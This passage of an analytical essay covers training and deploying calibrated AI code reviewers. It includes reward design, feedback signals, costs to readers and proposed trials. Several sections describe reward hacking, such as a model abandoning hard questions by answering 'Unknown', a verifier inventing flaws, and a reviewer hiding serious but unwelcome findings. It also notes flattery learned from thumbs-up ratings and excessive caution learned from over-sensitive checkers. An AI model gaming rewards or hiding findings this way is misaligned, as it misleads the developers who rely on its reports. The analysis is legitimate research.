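| Correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration term greatly improved the confidence labels with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration term still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and a reviewer trained on one company's code might do no better on another's. A separate model trained to judge the first one's answers came fairly close, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, but this requires running two models.

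The two terms have to be balanced carefully. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Doubling the Brier penalty in Damani and colleagues' reward changes the average reward for an honestly reported confidence *p* to *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model then scores higher by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong, for example by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

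On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% when only correctness counted, 20.3% with the ordinary Brier penalty and 9.6% with the doubled one. On the easiest questions, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy proportionally less, from 62.7% to 53.0%. It made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A reviewer that gave up in the same way would leave out doubtful findings, including the serious ones.

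Other papers take different approaches to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reward training made a small model overconfident and that further training on example answers restored its calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a Brier reward but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

A review needs a separate confidence label for each finding. In the nearest equivalent, *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write factual passages with a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Another model checked the sentences against evidence, and a logarithmic score rewarded labels that matched the results. During training, one model's calibration error fell by more than 80%. The main reward did not penalise a false sentence as long as its label was low, so a reviewer trained this way might pad its list with invented findings labelled as doubtful.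 The researchers found no sign of padding in their models, but they had also added a small bonus for factual accuracy.

The three projects that added a confidence score to the reward and reported how training went trained models to answer questions, solve mathematics problems or write factual text. None trained a model to criticise somebody's work.

### Rewards for critiques

Researchers have also trained models on critiques, but mostly without asking for a true probability. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. Experts scored a set of proofs by the same rules, which gave the training an outside standard for severity. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the expert score.

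Shao and colleagues realised that a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second model to rate whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model gave those ratings, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

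The reward also has the linear form that discourages a verifier from reporting its doubt. If the verifier assigns a 30% chance to a fatal gap in a proof and a 70% chance to the proof being complete, it maximizes its expected reward by giving a score of 1. If it assigns a 40% chance to each and a 20% chance to minor errors, the score that maximizes its expected reward is 0.5, even though minor errors are the least likely possibility. A reader could easily mistake that score for a mild criticism.

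Another approach is to reward a critic when its comments lead to a better answer. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model solved school mathematics problems, a second criticised the solutions, and the first revised them. Rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was right made it too cautious, so it left many wrong answers uncorrected. Giving it 1 point for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for leaving a right one intact made it so aggressive that it spoiled right answers. *ReCrit* (2026) scores four outcomes and heavily penalises turning a right answer into a wrong one.

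These points imply a threshold for objecting. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that an objection always corrects a wrong answer and always makes a right one wrong.

| Reward | Gained by correcting a wrong answer | Lost by spoiling a right one | Objecting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, revised answer is right | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Xi and colleagues, extra for corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
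| *ReCrit* | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.59 |

The first two thresholds fit what Xi and colleagues observed, although they mainly blame the critic's poor judgement of which answers were right. With each of their rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind. They solved this by first training the critic on verdicts alone, then adding the reward for good revisions while still rewarding correct verdicts.

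No published work up to late 2026 seems to have trained a reviewer by applying a proper scoring rule to each of its objections. Rewards already exist for calibration and for critiques, so combining them would be a natural next step.

### Learning from readers' reactions

Developers of review tools can also train on readers' feedback. Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment from its review service and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. In its documentation, it asks users to give a thumbs-down if a finding is "wrong or noisy". Wrong and noisy findings need different corrections, since a wrong one should have had a lower confidence and a noisy one a lower severity.

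Most readers don't rate review comments. At Google, developers rated only about 10% of the automated comments described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), although they resolved about 40%. In a test by the software company Atlassian, engineers rated a comment in 4% of reviews, or 8.8% when the reviewer had more context. Loker (2025), in *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, argues that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teaches a reviewer to flatter, hedge and make safe remarks about formatting while burying larger concerns. Loker gives no data from code review and works for CodeRabbit, which sells an alternative based on developers' written explanations. Still, a thumbs-up rewards whatever pleased the reader, which may have been the tone. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) tries to get more information from each rating by having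 a model turn it and any written remarks into a one-sentence critique, which then helps train a judge of review comments.

Code changes are a more plentiful signal. Atlassian trained a filter on more than 53,000 comments, each labelled by whether the author later changed the line it referred to. The filter reads the comment but not the code, so it can't check whether the comment is true. Even so, authors changed their code after 40–45% of the comments it let through, about the same rate as for comments by people. The filter has presumably learned which kinds of comment developers act on.

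The objections most likely to prompt a change are not always the most valuable. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point when the analyst makes a change in response to an objection and loses 1 when the analyst doesn't. The objection to the misspelt column label has a 0.95 probability of prompting a change, so it earns 0.9 points on average. The objection to the date has a probability of only 0.3, so it loses 0.4 points on average, even though checking the date would save the analyst an average of 12 minutes. The reviewer therefore learns to report the typo and keep quiet about the date. It scores zero for keeping quiet even if the date is wrong, because the analyst has no objection to respond to.

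*CodeReviewBench* uses developers' actions to score review tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks could not reveal a preference for easy suggestions over useful ones, so they had experts judge 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded. Across 11 tools, the experts' accuracy ratings correlated at 0.69 with the precision scores based on developers' actions. Those actions therefore contain information about quality, at least for comparing tools, but the correlation could weaken if toolmakers train on them directly.

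Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and code changes don't show which flaws the reviewer never raised. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, learns from problems that it missed and human reviewers flagged, as well as from downvotes and replies. This helps only with flaws that a person noticed. In Zhang and colleagues' set of 136 expert-labelled issues, all 20 tools tested missed the same six. Zhao also counts every unresolved finding as a false positive, and Cursor has kept changes to Bugbot that raised the share of findings resolved. Such changes could suppress correct findings that developers had no time to fix. By planting known flaws in sound work, as researchers have done with scientific papers, the reviewer's developer could also penalise it for flaws it fails to raise.

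### One checker for training and another for people

Trębacz and colleagues keep the over-sensitive checks used to train Codex separate from the reviewer that developers use. The training checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to rely on guesses about what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification, and developers lose trust in it if it presents guesses about their intentions as fact.

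Trębacz and colleagues warn that one verifier used for both jobs could fail at both. A model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that would make its reviews frustrating to read. They therefore treat reviewing for people as a separate training task.

The separation is only partial, because the same underlying model both writes and reviews code. OpenAI watches for signs that the model has learned to game its own checks, but has no direct way to measure this. One proxy is how often authors change the code after a comment. They did so 46% of the time when Codex wrote the whole pull request and 53% when people did. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two groups of pull requests may contain different kinds of problem.

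A well-informed training checker could also help a less informed reviewer learn honest labels. In the hospital example, the checker could check the date against the study protocol. The reviewer would not see the protocol, but would receive a Brier penalty based on the checker's verdict. Over many such cases, it would learn to assign a 30% chance of error when scripts like this one are wrong 30% of the time.

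The checker's mistakes would also distort the labels. Suppose the checker confirms 80% of real flaws and 10% of false ones. It will then confirm 73% of the findings that have a 90% chance of being real, so the reviewer gets its best score by labelling them 73%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) addresses this kind of error by using mathematics problems with known answers to calibrate the judge that supplies the reward.

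## Who bears the cost of graded objections

Even when a reviewer labels its findings honestly, the reader has to stop other work, read the findings and check some of them. False objections may lead to wrong changes, and the reader may skip real flaws and take the blame later. Labels can remove some of these burdens, but they shift others from the reviewer to the reader.

### An account in minutes

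The reviewer in the earlier example, with 100 findings of which 24 are real, could report them in two ways. It could report only the top two groups, without grades, and the reader would check all 40 findings. Or it could report all 100 with grades, and the reader would check the same 40 and skip the rest. The table is based on assumed times of half a minute to read each finding and 15 minutes to stop work and return to it, and on the hospital figures for everything else.

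| Cost in minutes | Top two groups, no grades | All 100, graded |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 | 50 |
| Checking | 400 | 400 |
| Interruption | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong changes and other damage from false objections | 380 | 380 |
| Real flaws that the reviewer kept back | 360 | 0 |
| Real flaws that the reader skipped | 0 | 360 |
| Total | 1,175 | 1,205 |

The grades add 30 minutes of reading without removing anything. The same three real flaws in the bottom group still go unfixed, but now because the reader passed over them.

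Grades reduce checking if the reader would otherwise have checked all 100 findings. They don't reduce interruptions, which only deferring or bundling the findings can do, because interruptions depend on when findings arrive. A confidence label can prevent a wrong change by prompting the reader to check before editing, but a high one may discourage checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company. One described AI comments that make no sense but look plausible enough for people to change the code and introduce problems.

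Graded objections also shift blame to the reader, though this is harder to express in minutes. People can blame the tool for a flaw it never mentioned, but if it listed the flaw at 5%, the record shows that the reader was warned and did nothing, even though skipping the check was the right decision. A reader who fears this will check too much. With the hospital figures, checking a 5% finding starts to seem worthwhile when missing the flaw feels as bad as losing 580 minutes instead of 120. A reader who then checks all 60 findings in the bottom group loses 1,380 minutes, or 23 hours, on average.

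An experiment at Meta suggests that people feel obliged to check whatever a tool shows them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system that writes code to address comments made by human reviewers. In a randomised trial, reviewers who could see these fixes spent 6.7% longer looking at each change (the paper also gives 5.5%). Engineers said they felt compelled to vet the fixes before approving anything. Meta then collapsed the fixes for reviewers but kept showing them to the code's authors. A second trial found no significant increase in time, and authors applied the fixes about as often as before. Checking the fixes now fell mainly to the authors, which Meta considers appropriate.

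A label without evidence can leave the reader to do most of the investigation. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when AI-written code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. An objection marked "40% likely" with no hint of how to check it creates similar work for its reader.

### What developers do with the comments

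*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, referred 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. But CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments on code in these projects, so more than 90% got no reply. Developers who agree may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have more reason to write back, so the acceptance rate across all comments could be much higher. It could also be lower, if silence usually means that nobody acted.

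The classification was also biased towards rejection. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies and was told to count any reply that neither agreed nor called in a colleague as a rejection. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would therefore count as having rejected its comment.

Other studies define success differently, which partly explains why their figures vary so much.

| Source of comments | What counts as success | Share of comments |
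|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit (Lin and colleagues) | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% of those with replies |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | The author addresses it with a code change | 52.7% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex (Cynthia and colleagues) | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9%, 67.2% and 54.8% |
| Older AI tools on GitHub (Sun and colleagues) | The code changes in response | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |
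| People, in the same study | The code changes in response | 60% |

A resolved discussion doesn't always mean a fix, but the third row also misses some comments that developers accepted. Of the 15,652 comments that stayed unresolved, only 1,056 got a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of those discussions and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them without marking it as resolved.

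None of these rates measures how long developers spent dealing with a comment. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned of a "critical" fault that would make a page request more results forever. The developer replied that the fault could not occur because the server decides whether there is another page of results. The severity label was a reason to look at the warning, but it didn't help the developer dismiss it, which required knowing how the server worked. In another example, CodeRabbit marked a comment as a nitpick and said the tests were fine, but offered to shorten them anyway. The developer still wrote a reply defending the tests.

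Of the rejected comments, 42% were valid but unwanted, because the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler solution or preferred a different style. A confidence label would not have saved these developers any work, because a comment correctly labelled as 90% likely to be right can still require the author to explain why the code should stay as it is.

Another 43% of the rejected comments described problems that did not exist. Lin and colleagues attribute 43.4% of these to misreading the code under review and 43.0% to a limited understanding of the system's design. The reviewer could have avoided many of the misreadings by rereading the code, so labelling them low-confidence would give the developer work that the reviewer should have done. But sometimes only the developer can answer a question about the design.

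The work may also fall mostly on a project's busiest people. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers, roughly the most active fifth in each project, accounted for 78.1% of the Copilot comments that developers resolved on their own pull requests. This may be because core developers open most of the pull requests.

Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the question, 89% had checked whether AI comments were valid, and 4% mostly ignored them. At least half the time, 53% found comments too long or complex, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify.

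Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who had never used it. Overloaded developers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI review adds to the load. But if AI review saves time, the saving was too small to show up in the survey.

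### A cleaner top grade and a longer list

A reviewer can make its top-graded comments more precise and still give readers more to sort through. In CodeRabbit's own test, Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort produced more precise actionable comments than the usual mix of models, but its full list of comments was less precise and had far more nitpicks.

CodeRabbit does not give the total number of comments. The counts below are invented, but they roughly reproduce its precision figures for a set of 100 known issues.

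| | Usual mix | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable comments | 174 | 140 |
| Actionable comments that match a known issue | 61 | 55 |
| Nitpicks | 25 | 100 |
| Nitpicks that match a known issue | 4 | 14 |
| All comments that match no known issue | 134 | 171 |

In this illustration, a team that looks only at actionable comments sees a shorter and more accurate list. But the total number of comments has risen by a fifth, and the number that match no known issue by more than a quarter. (Some of those may describe real bugs outside the set.)

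Whether this takes the reader more time depends on how long each nitpick takes to check. If an actionable comment takes ten minutes and a nitpick takes one, the total falls from 1,765 minutes to 1,500. It rises only if each nitpick takes more than about four and a half minutes. For a reader who spends ten minutes on every comment, the total rises from 1,990 minutes to 2,400.

Readers who skip the nitpicks save the most time but learn of six fewer known issues than before. More of the known issues are now among the nitpicks, so someone who reads everything might learn of slightly more known issues than with the usual mix. Measuring only the precision of the top grade would miss all of this. CodeRabbit likewise advises teams to measure both what a model finds and how much developers must sift through.

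### When the reader is an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't get tired of reading reviews, but it can do more damage by acting on a finding than a person would by ignoring it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a chain of three agents working on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bug fixes and new features. The first agent wrote a solution, the second reviewed it, and the third acted on the review. The average score did not change significantly, but some code that had worked no longer did.

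Imbue gave fixers either the full review comments, with more than 6,000 characters of reasoning, or a summary of under 1,000 characters. The table shows how many lines the fixers changed, over 64 trials.

| Fixer | Review text | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

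Sonnet, the weaker model, changed more than twice as much code when it had the full text of the review as when it had only a summary. In the worst case, the review raised three real points about a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests: a memory leak, a double full stop and some unused code. With the summary, Sonnet dealt with all three in four lines without changing the score. With the full text, it restructured eight files, and the score fell to 8 out of 17. The objections were correct, so better confidence labels would not have prevented the drop.

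Imbue's original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. Imbue then tried softer versions, such as telling the fixer to address issues only when confident that the fix was correct. All of these reduced Sonnet's excessive changes and prevented the worst regressions, while Opus behaved much the same as before. The exact wording mattered little, as long as the fixer was free to skip hard issues.

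Letting the fixer skip issues shifts the burden again. Imbue recommends that people concentrate on whatever the fixer leaves out, so they end up with the hardest findings. Imbue does not report how many real issues went unfixed under the softer instructions. A team could have the fixer list the findings it skipped and why, since otherwise nobody will know which flaws remain.

The experiment varied the length of the review and the fixer's instructions but did not vary severity or confidence labels. It still suggests that the best format depends on the reader. A person may need the full reasoning to check an objection, while a weaker agent may do less harm with a short description and a narrow task.

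### Trusting a clean review

Readers can ignore a reviewer that raises too many objections, or rely too much on one that raises few. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that people flooded with false positives start ignoring the feedback and miss the real issues. This resembles alert fatigue in doctors. A survey respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that people would assume the code had no problems beyond those the bot mentioned.

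That assumption is unsafe. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and 33 of the 35 correct ones in Shen and colleagues' test. If 20% of a team's patches were wrong by the same standard, 11% of the accepted patches would still be wrong, so approval would roughly halve the risk.

Clean reviews are also common. Codex comments on only 36% of the pull requests it wrote entirely itself. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. They also say fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but give no figures.

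*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested over-reliance in an experiment with planted bugs. Some participants started from an automated review and others wrote their own. Both groups' reviews identified a median of 50% of the bugs. The automated reviews had already listed an average of 42%, so the people who received them added very little. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the automated reviews led participants to find more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones, and did not save them time or make them more confident.

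The reviews came from older models, and a current model would probably list more of the bugs. But if readers stop searching once they have a list, they will still miss the flaws it leaves out, and severity and confidence labels cannot help them find those.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests showing the automated review only after people have submitted their own comments. People then search independently, but they spend time finding flaws that the tool had already found. It would take less of people's time if the AI reviewer stated what it could not check. If the hospital assistant finds no bugs, it could write, "I had no access to the study protocol, so I could not check which date the study needs." The analyst would then know to check the date.

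Developers have few remedies for over-reliance on AI reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents suggested ways to deal with imprecise or badly presented comments and with authors who ignored comments, but no way to deal with over-reliance.

### Comparing formats on identical findings

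No trial published by early December 2026 seems to have given readers the same findings in ungraded, graded, bundled and parked form. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept nine code changes, with advice from GPT-4o in three formats.

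| What participants saw | Agreed with the advice | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Verdict and review comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| Verdict, comments and explanations beside the code | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Participants agreed significantly more often when they saw comments than when they saw only the verdict. The differences in time were not significant, and neither was the drop in agreement when the researchers added explanations. A randomisation error paired some changes with some formats too often, so differences between the changes may explain part of the results.

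The advice always matched what the project had decided, which is the main limitation for judging objections. Agreeing was therefore always right, so a format that made people accept anything would have scored best. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that tests each of the three formats with both correct and flawed advice. This would show whether a format helps people reject false objections, but it would not test severity or confidence labels.

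*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) offers a useful template. Each participant reviewed four code samples with zero to four planted bugs. The researchers kept the code the same and randomly varied the labels for the author's seniority and use of AI.

A trial of graded objections could give each participant four changes to a project they know, with 12 findings on each. Four findings would be real and eight false, and each change would also contain a planted bug that no finding mentions. Each participant would see four formats in random order:

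1. Only the findings above a threshold, without grades.
2. All 12 findings, without grades.
3. All 12, with severity and confidence labels.
4. The serious findings separately and the rest in one bundle.

The researchers would record how long participants spent reading and checking, which wrong changes they made, which real flaws they left unfixed and whether they found the unmentioned bug. They could measure interruption by delivering the findings during another task. To study blame, they could show other developers a record of a skipped warning that proved right and ask who was responsible.

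Another group should get the same labels shuffled among the findings. If shuffled labels work as well as accurate ones, readers are not benefiting from the information in the labels. The researchers should also calculate the total time lost under each format for several values of a missed flaw, because the best format when a missed flaw counts as five minutes may be the worst when it counts as 600.

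Such a trial would need more people than Gao and colleagues had. It would need roughly 350 real findings per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of real flaws fixed. At four findings per participant, that is about 90 people per format, or more if careful participants fix far more of the flaws than careless ones do.

Parking a concern needs a separate trial lasting weeks or months, since the main risk is that nobody returns to it. A company that can randomise its review tools, as Meta does, could run this trial on real pull requests. The company would not know in advance which concerns were real, so experts would have to check a sample, including concerns that everyone else had forgotten.
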